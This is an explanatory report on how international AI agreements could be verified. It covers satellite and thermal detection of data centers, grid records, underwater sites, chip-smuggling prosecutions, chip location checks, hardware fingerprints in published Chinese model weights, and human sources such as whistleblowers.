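The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar deep inland could help guide defensive missiles, which the treaty strictly limited. In mid-1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was about 750 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across thousands of kilometers of Soviet territory.

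The pictures were enough to establish a violation because the rule concerned a radar's location and direction. Even so, the dispute lasted six years. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and the United States replied that the radar's design and direction suited early warning. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that it broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union later dismantled it.

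Satellites missed the first years of the radar's construction, but a radar takes so long to build that the United States could still object before it was working. A photograph of a data center's roof can help analysts estimate how many chips are inside, but it can't show whether a training run passed 10²⁴ FLOP.

### From cooling units to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large AI data center needs cooling equipment in proportion to its power. Most of that equipment is outdoors. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said the team focuses on cooling because it often has little direct information about power.

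Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. It then works from the cooling equipment to the chips:

1. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure them. Counting fans can take images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.
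2. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into cooling capacity.
3. Dividing by an allowance for other sources of heat, such as lighting and power supplies, gives the power of the computing equipment.
4. Dividing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips.

Suppose an image shows 50 cooling units, each with a capacity of 2 MW. The allowance in this invented example is 1.1, and each H100 needs 1.45 kW in total.

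| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity | 50 × 2 MW | 100 MW |
| Power of the computing equipment | 100 MW / 1.1 | 91 MW |
| Number of chips | 91 MW / 1.45 kW | about 63,000 H100s |

One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for the building, close to the figure of about 212 MW implied by the water flow stated in a permit.

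The model is sometimes less accurate. According to the manufacturers' specifications, a unit's true capacity could be twice the estimate or half of it, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, Epoch AI's results have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of reference values from other evidence, but it adjusted the model using some of those values, so some agreement is to be expected. Its further analysis suggests that an estimate of computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

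For the invented site, that would mean anything from 45,000 to 88,000 H100s. Satellites can expose a declaration that is wrong by half, but not a 2 percent error, such as declaring 63,000 chips and having 64,000. According to the figures behind the MIRI draft, the extra thousand chips could finish a forbidden training run in 12 days.

Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause even larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model estimated 1.5 GW, which is implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

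The type of chip also matters, and analysts usually infer it from what the owner was buying at the time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of power for computing, or about 840 per megawatt. By late 2028 it projects 904,000 on 395 MW, or nearly 2,300 per megawatt. An analyst who got the power right but the chip generation wrong could misjudge the site's computing capacity by a factor of almost three.

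More evidence narrows the range. For the Stargate data center that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources that put power between 139 and 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW. American companies also have to apply for air quality permits for their diesel generators, and many local governments put the documents online, but a monitor can't count on finding such documents in other countries.

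*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's coverage had grown to an estimated 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is unlisted because Epoch AI prioritizes large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and is still extending its search beyond the United States, not because the sites are secret.

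But the researchers usually start with a lead. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, noticed freshly cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. These cases show that a company's data centers can be identified by their familiar buildings. They are weaker evidence that researchers could find a government project that was kept out of the news and housed in a building of a new design.

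### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two data centers with what companies and officials had said about them.

The first is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024, Khazna announced that it had started building a 100 MW data center there and would have it running by the third quarter of 2025. A free satellite image from the day before the announcement confirmed that work had started. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed that builders had not finished the foundations. The steel did not appear to be nearing completion until August.

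FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." The original opening date looked unrealistic anyway, and by April the company was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase. Khazna had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress. A party to an AI agreement would more often have a reason to understate its progress, and dated images would help expose that too.

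An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that identified the project as a data center.

The second site is Colossus, the data center of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 the authorities offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines to help power it. In spring 2025, photographs from a chartered airplane showed 35. FAS calls this a clear violation. After public complaints xAI began removing turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines the authorities had approved by then.

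As at Krasnoyarsk, the rule concerned large outdoor objects, so photographs could reveal a breach. They revealed much less about the computing. Power estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The images could not show the chips, the fan speeds, or what the machines were used for.

FAS finds satellite images better suited to tracking construction than to monitoring a finished site, where little changes except the cars in the parking lot. Images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of servers a hall will hold. Because the images are archived, a government that suspects a building can check years later how it was built.

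### How small a site can be found

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how a data center's outward signs fade as it gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
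| 100 | 0.1 MW | a few small air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a bank of towers beside a small building is suspicious. However, nearly all of the country's roughly 5.9 million commercial buildings are below that size, so well over 150,000 of these smaller buildings have a tower. Most would have smaller rooftop models, which analysts would have to distinguish from the towers at an AI data center.

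Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

The 10 MW limit is based on a single data center classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They do not report how many large sites were in the sample or the false alarm rate.

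Both omissions matter. If the sample had 20 large sites, the true detection rate could be as low as 86 percent despite the perfect score. If it had five, the rate could be as low as 55 percent. A detection rate also means little without a false alarm rate, because software that labels every building a data center would find all the real ones. The four misses do not show that the detection limit is 10 MW either, since the largest of them drew only 3.2 MW.

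FAS is less optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten about finding data centers without a lead. It warns that even those of 50 to 100 MW or more may look too ordinary for an analyst to spot. Intelligence agencies may do better than either study suggests, because they have better images and other sources.

The limit will also shift as hardware improves, because satellites reveal cooling and power rather than the computation that agreements restrict. A 10 MW site would contain about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the density Epoch AI estimates for Omaha today, and about 23,000 at the density it projects for 2028.

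### Comparison with the proposed limits

Whether it matters that a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents escapes detection depends on the agreement. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set a limit on training. The MIRI draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Building the Pause Button*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the limit at 10²⁵. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set it at 10²⁷. On the assumptions behind the MIRI figures, a hidden cluster would reach these limits in the following times:

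| Ban on training above | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI) | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

A party would need a cluster of tens of thousands of H100-equivalents to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year. Satellites would have a good chance of finding a cluster that size unless the party hid it well. Under the two stricter limits, a cluster small enough to escape notice could finish a forbidden run in days or months.

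Two of the proposals also ban clusters above a certain computing speed. Measured in H100s running at 16-bit precision, Miotti and colleagues' cap is about 10,000 chips, which is at the limit of satellite detection, and Aguirre's is about 100,000. Both would require licenses for much smaller clusters, starting at about 100 and 1,000 chips respectively. Satellites could not enforce that requirement, and they would be even less useful for enforcing the MIRI draft's requirement to register clusters of more than 16 chips.

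The looser limits may have to become stricter. The MIRI paper assumes that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an agreement would have to lower a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP to 10²⁴ within about six years to keep pace.

### False leads

A search of a whole country also has to deal with innocent buildings that look suspicious. In a hypothetical search, one hidden data center stands among 100,000 buildings of roughly the right size. Software examines an image of each, detects a data center 90 percent of the time, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings:

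false leads = 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

The software would probably flag the hidden site, but the site would be one of about 1,000 leads, each with less than a 0.1 percent chance of being right. An analyst who needed a day for each lead would take more than four years to check them all. No government could request 1,000 challenge inspections. To cut the list to ten, the software would need a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent.

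Analysts can also shorten the list beforehand by removing declared sites and buildings that look unchanged in archived images since AI chips went on sale in large numbers. If that left 5,000 buildings, the same software would produce about 50 false leads. However, this would miss chips in an older building with no visible alterations.

Money would not be the main obstacle for a large state. According to FAS, commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, photographing all 9.6 million square kilometers of China once would cost about $144 million. Images sharp enough to count cooling fans would cost more.

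### Thermal images

An ordinary satellite photograph can show cooling equipment but not whether it is running. Thermal cameras record heat and work at night, although clouds block their view. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a working data center might stand out because its chips run constantly, so its temperature changes little over the day. According to the paper, satellites would probably have trouble telling AI data centers from other kinds.

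Low resolution has been a problem. In thermal images from the American satellite Landsat 8, each pixel covers 100 by 100 meters, five times the area of a building that could hold 10,000 H100s. The British company SatVu sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters, which would cover the same building with more than 160 pixels.

In December 2025 SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, and said it showed activity in the cooling systems and substations. The image supports the claim that heat shows whether a large computing site is running. But the site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, so the image also illustrates how little heat reveals about what the machines compute. It is a single example, so it gives no detection rate, and it comes from a company that sells these images. FAS leaves thermal imaging of data centers to future research, while Epoch AI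 sometimes uses thermal pictures from drones to establish when a site has started operating.

Drones and airplanes take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need permission to enter a country's airspace. The Open Skies Treaty gave its members the right to fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but the United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

### Grid records

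Electricity companies know which customers use a lot of power and when. A data center's demand stays high around the clock, whereas an office uses much more by day than by night. A monitor with access to the companies' records could search for large, steady loads, but many lawful customers also have such loads.

Koopmanschap and Barten list aluminum and other smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses as sites that use around 10 MW. Cryptocurrency mines are especially hard to tell apart from AI sites, and US officials have identified 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Several hundred to more than a thousand ordinary data centers worldwide are above 10 MW. At 1 MW, the list also includes hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. At 0.1 MW, a data center would be one of millions of similar electricity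 customers.

Billing meters usually store one figure for every 15 minutes or longer, so utility records would not show the once-a-second rhythm in power use that could reveal training at declared sites. To look for that rhythm beyond declared sites, a country would have to install faster meters at its large electricity customers.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and power records as independent checks, so a building that passes one might fail the other. But the two are unlikely to be that independent. Power turns into heat, so an innocent building with unusually large cooling equipment will often have an unusually large power bill too. In the hypothetical search, a second check with a 1 percent false alarm rate would cut the 1,000 false leads to ten if it were independent of the first. If half of the falsely flagged buildings also had steady loads, 500 would remain.

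Grid data is also harder to obtain than satellite images. A government can observe a site by satellite without permission, but grid records belong to utilities that the suspected state regulates or owns, and a site with its own generators may not appear in them. Grid data is therefore more useful to a government policing its own companies than to one monitoring a rival.

Monitoring network traffic or vibrations is unlikely to fill the gap. The heavy traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network, and the data entering and leaving the building look ordinary. Vibration sensors have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion, for instance about an underground facility, but can't be used to search a whole country.

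### Data centers under water

A few companies have put servers on the seabed, where the water cools them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model there without being noticed. Existing projects are far smaller than such a training run would require. Microsoft's best-known trial, which ran off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020, used 240 kW, whereas a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW.

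Teague and colleagues find that a finished site of that size would be difficult to detect:

- Heat: in most coastal waters, the warming at the surface would be smaller than the sea's natural variation, so thermal satellites would probably miss it.
- Sound: the electrical equipment would hum at a steady pitch, but a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers, usually inside the country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same pitch.
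- Images: neither cameras nor radar on satellites can detect equipment at the depths where companies now place it.

These are rough calculations, and nobody has tested them on a large underwater site.

Construction would be much easier to notice. Shipyards would have to build unusual numbers of pressure-resistant steel containers for the servers, and a ship would have to lay a heavy power cable to the shore. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables required. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has stopped broadcasting.

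Maintenance would give monitors more chances to detect an underwater data center. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Many faults in such clusters, though not all, require someone to unplug a part or clean a cable. An underwater operator would have to either bring equipment to the surface for these repairs or install a lot of spare capacity. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state is more likely to hide a data center on land, but they still recommend watching the shipyards and cable ships.

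## Traces in trade, finance, publications and released models

A secret program needs suppliers, money and staff, and it may eventually publish papers or release a product. All of this leaves evidence outside the program's own sites. Unlike a declaration, this evidence is not produced to inform the other parties. A supplier writes an invoice to get paid, and a laboratory advertises a job to attract applicants, but a foreign analyst may learn something from both. These records can also be false, but the seller, the shipping company and the bank each have their own record of a sale, so a buyer who wants to hide it has to deceive or recruit all of them.

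### Centrifuge parts bound for Libya

In early October 2003 the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship, was carrying containers from Dubai to Libya. American and British intelligence services knew that some of them held centrifuge parts, and the owner diverted the ship to the Italian port of Taranto at the German government's request. Officials there removed five containers with thousands of the parts, which a Malaysian factory had made for the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

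Precision centrifuge parts have few other uses, unlike the aluminum tubes that American analysts misread in Iraq. The cargo was therefore strong evidence that Libya was acquiring a uranium enrichment plant. Libya had been talking secretly with Britain and the United States about its weapons programs since March. Later in October it let their experts visit, and in December it publicly gave up the programs. People involved in the talks disagree about how much the seizure influenced Libya's decision.

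The seized parts showed what Libya was buying but not how far its program had progressed. Libya had ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges. When inspectors arrived, they found that it had assembled only small test groups and that the bulk deliveries lacked rotors, the fast-spinning tubes that enrich the uranium. The seizure also missed a container, which stayed on the ship and reached Libya in March 2004.

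The two services could identify the right containers because they had spent years infiltrating Khan's network. Without their intelligence, customs officers would have had little reason to open them.

### Silence in the physics journals

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and they reported it in an American journal. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the city's university library to see whether anyone abroad had responded. He found no response and no new American papers on nuclear fission. The physicists who had led the field were not publishing on other subjects either. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a uranium bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

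Flyorov was right, as American physicists and journal editors had begun to hold back papers on uranium in 1940. The gap was conspicuous because physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939. The Soviet government restarted its uranium work in September 1942, but it is less clear how much Flyorov's letter mattered, since Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on bomb research there.

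Silence is evidence of a secret program only if researchers would otherwise have published. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a secret program exists, and that such a program would certainly stop all publication. If there were only a 5 percent chance of silence without a program, silence would raise the analyst's estimate to 69 percent. If that chance were 80 percent, the estimate would rise only to 12 percent.

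AI today is closer to the second case, because companies already keep their methods secret from competitors. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site and found no public information about which chips were used to train more than 40 percent of them. If twenty specialists in large training runs left their employers within a few months and stopped appearing at conferences, that might be more revealing than such missing information.

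### What sales, customs, financing and hiring can show

Developers still disclose some information. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that, of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90 percent were trained on Western hardware. Job advertisements can fill some of the gaps. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* describes a ByteDance advertisement for an engineer to speed up its main language model with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. The advertisement suggests that ByteDance relies on Nvidia chips, but it does not show how many it uses or whether it owns or rents them.

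Chip makers' sales records can show who bought chips, and customs records can show which country they entered. Epoch AI estimates that Malaysia imported about 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, according to UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models*. They would need about 400 MW at the 1.45 kW per H100 used earlier. If Malaysia's AI data centers could supply only 250 MW (an invented figure), about 100,000 chips would have to be in storage, in transit or in another country. This comparison would give investigators a reason to ask the importers for serial numbers, but it could not detect the loss of 1,000 chips. The worldwide chip balance is even less precise.

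Large purchases also need financing, which can show up in loan agreements, company accounts and payments from abroad. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s, at about $30 million, is too small to stand out in a large company's accounts, and a government can pay for one out of a secret budget. Some people who study company accounts have a financial stake in what they find. UA.News reports that Culper, an investment firm that profits when share prices fall, claimed in May that much of Nvidia's revenue came from Chinese demand, through data centers abroad or through smuggling.

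### Chip-smuggling cases

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers who evade these controls face many of the obstacles that a party to an AI agreement would face in equipping a hidden cluster.

In the largest case, prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the American server maker Super Micro and two associates in March 2026 (AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). They allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. The alleged conspirators reportedly put dummy servers in boxes with Super Micro labels for inspectors to find, while the real ones were already on their way (TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*). An inspector would have detected the dummies by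 checking whether the chips could sign a random number. The vice president has pleaded not guilty.

In October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, a California computer dealer whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that one order was for 27 H100 servers, for a total of about $7.6 million. If each server held eight chips, that is about $35,000 per chip, and $300 million would have bought about 8,500 chips. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden training run in about a day and a half.

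*Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, November 2025) describes a smaller group that allegedly bought chips through a front company called Janford Realtor. Prosecutors traced wire transfers from China to the sellers. Maruccia counts 50 H200s among the chips that reached China, but the Justice Department said that agents had stopped that shipment and that about 400 older A100s had got through. In another case, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas pleaded guilty in October 2025 to a scheme to export at least $160 million in H100s and H200s. His company had received more than $50 million from China.

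The most troubling account comes from unnamed sources rather than prosecutors. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a claim that smugglers installed chips in data centers in permitted countries, waited until they had passed inspection, and then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. If this is true, a single inspection after delivery gives little assurance.

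Prosecutors have mostly not said what first alerted them, so the payments, false paperwork and relabeled goods in the court records may have come to light only after a tip. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often smuggling succeeds. The office of US senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At Lui's price, $100 million would buy about 2,800 H100s.

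The evidence best shows whether someone acquired chips and roughly how many. It is much weaker once the chips leave the last documented address, and it shows almost nothing about what they compute. It also arrives late. For example, prosecutors charged Lui about two years after the alleged shipments.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check can show whether a chip is still near its approved address. Over the internet, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number to sign, as an inspector could on site, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, and in optical fiber signals cover only about 200 km per millisecond, so:

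greatest possible distance = round-trip time / 2 × signal speed

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away by fiber. Shanghai is about 3,700 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 37 milliseconds by fiber, or 25 by a radio link at the speed of light. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network was busy.

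The method fails if someone copies the secret key out of the chip and uses it to answer from another machine near the server. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't answer, so investigators would know which chip had gone missing and where it last replied from, but not where it is now.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, could make such checks a condition of export. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. The approved version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported chips, and would let the department choose periodic audits instead of electronic checks. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*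 (2026) that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so owners could prepare for the auditors. The dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment suggest that this concern is realistic.

The industry has given conflicting answers about whether electronic tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

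On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by December 4 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

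The committee's text applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. An AI agreement would also have to cover chips inside the United States, chips that China makes, and chips already installed elsewhere. Even perfect location checks would not reveal who was using a chip, because a customer in another country can rent it over the internet.

### Hardware traces in published models

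On November 12, 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a way to infer from a finished model which chips its developer had used. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* applies the method to models that anyone can download. Six models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a US license, and none have been reported.

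Before training, software fills a model with random-looking starting values. It computes them from a single number, the seed, so the same seed and settings always give the same values. The chip divides this work among many threads that run in parallel, and the number of threads determines where each value ends up. In DePue's simplified example, one thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97 when there are 48 threads, and positions 1, 41 and 81 when there are 40.

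Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, gives the real numbers. A Hopper chip such as the H100 uses 270,336 threads for a large job. The Blackwell B200 and B300 use 303,104, and the GB200 and GB300 use 311,296. Training changes most of the starting values, but some survive almost intact, for example those reserved for symbols that never occurred in the training data. DePue used them as follows:

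1. He searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best reproduced the surviving values.
2. He tested the winning combination on other weights from the same model that he had left out of the search.
3. For two of the models, he generated the starting values again on real Blackwell chips.

With 6 trillion attempts, some combination will fit fairly well by chance. DePue expected the best chance match to be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it.

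The physical tests are also persuasive. In *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, Kasanmascheff reports that a B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of weights selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An H100 reproduced the surviving values of the older DeepSeek-V3, and neither chip could reproduce the other model's values. When the seed was changed by one, the results no longer matched.

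DePue's method also agreed with developers' public statements for all 24 models whose hardware they had disclosed. With a sample this small, its true accuracy on similar models could still be as low as 88 percent, but the physical tests give further reason to trust the main finding.

| Model | Developer | Matching Nvidia chips | Estimated number of chips | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
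| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | no separate estimate | |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |

The chip numbers are much less certain than the chip types. They start from a standard approximation:

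training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DePue then divided each model's total by the FLOP one chip can perform in two to three months (six to eight weeks for V4-Flash) at 35 percent of its top speed. For DeepSeek-V3, this gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed. But the weights don't reveal how long training took or how many tokens the developer used, and The Vanguard notes that the authors are not confident in the estimates.

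Unemployment Labs also qualifies the main finding. The match identifies the kind of chip that produced a model's starting values, but the developer could have trained the model on different hardware. A specially configured AMD chip can also produce the same layouts. DePue ruled this out only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where 363 of 377 telltale values matched Nvidia's arithmetic and none matched AMD's, but he considers it very unlikely for the other five models. The six models may represent only five large training runs, because Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as K3 and may be a further-trained version of it.

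The study also does not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. Tom's Hardware could find no law against Chinese companies renting Blackwell chips abroad (*Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*). However, Eastland reports that a November Commerce Department rule took a first step toward blocking Chinese access to clusters large enough to train advanced models. In July a White House official alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand. The traces in Kimi K3 are consistent with the alleged chips but can't confirm which country they were in.

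Outside checks were still incomplete in mid-November. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had independently checked the results, but he did not name them. The article also cites an analysis by New Runtime, which found data for only five sets of weights in the public code and no outside group that had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. These gaps limit how well the study has been confirmed, but they do not show that its method is wrong. The four Chinese companies had not commented in the reports that The Vanguard reviewed.

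Now that the method is public, evading it should be easy. A developer could generate the starting values on an old Hopper chip and then train on Blackwell, and the weights would point to Hopper. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, a US official already expected in early 2026 that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of American chips before its next release. DePue found traces in V4-Flash, but Kasanmascheff reports that he found none in the later V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have removed them deliberately, or it may have used different software or hardware.

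The method also requires published weights. Unlike a company that wants outside developers to adopt its model, a government that trains a forbidden model for its own use has no reason to publish the weights. To detect such a model, analysts would have to rely on evidence from purchases, payments and missing chips, or on someone inside the program.

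## Whistleblowers, defectors and interviews

A whistleblower is an insider who reports a suspected violation to someone who can act on it. For example, an engineer might tell inspectors that her employer runs an unregistered cluster. Monitors can also learn from other insiders, who come forward in different ways and can offer different information.

| Human source | Who starts the contact | What monitors get |
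|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | the insider | a specific suspected violation, usually close to the insider's own work |
| Defector | the insider, by moving to another country | whatever the person remembers or carries out, but nothing later |
| Recruited spy | usually a foreign intelligence service | answers to that service's questions, sometimes for years |
| Interviewed employee | the monitors | answers to agreed questions, including unintended contradictions |
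| Employee who resigns with a public warning | the insider | an opinion about a danger, but no violation to investigate |

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 and warned that the technology might threaten humanity. He said Google had acted responsibly and did not accuse it of any violation, so an inspector would have had nothing to investigate. A defector can also be a whistleblower if they report a violation.

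Baker and colleagues treat spying separately from whistleblower programs and interviews because it doesn't need the monitored state's cooperation. They would leave spying to governments, which already do it. An international agency with its own spies would create a new risk for its members, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services anyway.

### What insiders know

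Someone who works in a building can explain what it is for, which a satellite photograph may not show. An insider may also know whether a gap in a declaration was a mistake or was ordered by superiors, and can identify a site that no analyst was watching.

Many people would know something about a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues list builders, maintenance workers, guards, chip and electricity suppliers, and finance, procurement and legal staff. If a company instead misused a registered cluster, the witnesses would mostly be researchers, the cluster's managers and the officials who gave the orders.

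A state that wanted to fool the monitoring equipment would need specialists in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in this field, including graduate students. Monitors might be able to identify the leading researchers and offer them a way to report violations.

These sources also need little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programs and interviews as feasible in less than a year, while most of the technical methods it covers still need years of research.

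### Vanunu and the floors below ground

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona from 1977 to 1985. On two nights in September 1985 he secretly photographed a plant called Machon 2, and he left Israel in January 1986 with about 60 pictures. The Sunday Times published his account in *Revealed* on October 5, 1986. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the secret program he exposed did not violate it.

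Foreign governments already knew about Dimona. The map of the site in Glaser and Miller (2011) draws on a US government memo from 1961. But only two floors of the Machon 2 building were above ground. According to Vanunu, it had six more below, where workers separated plutonium and made parts for nuclear weapons.

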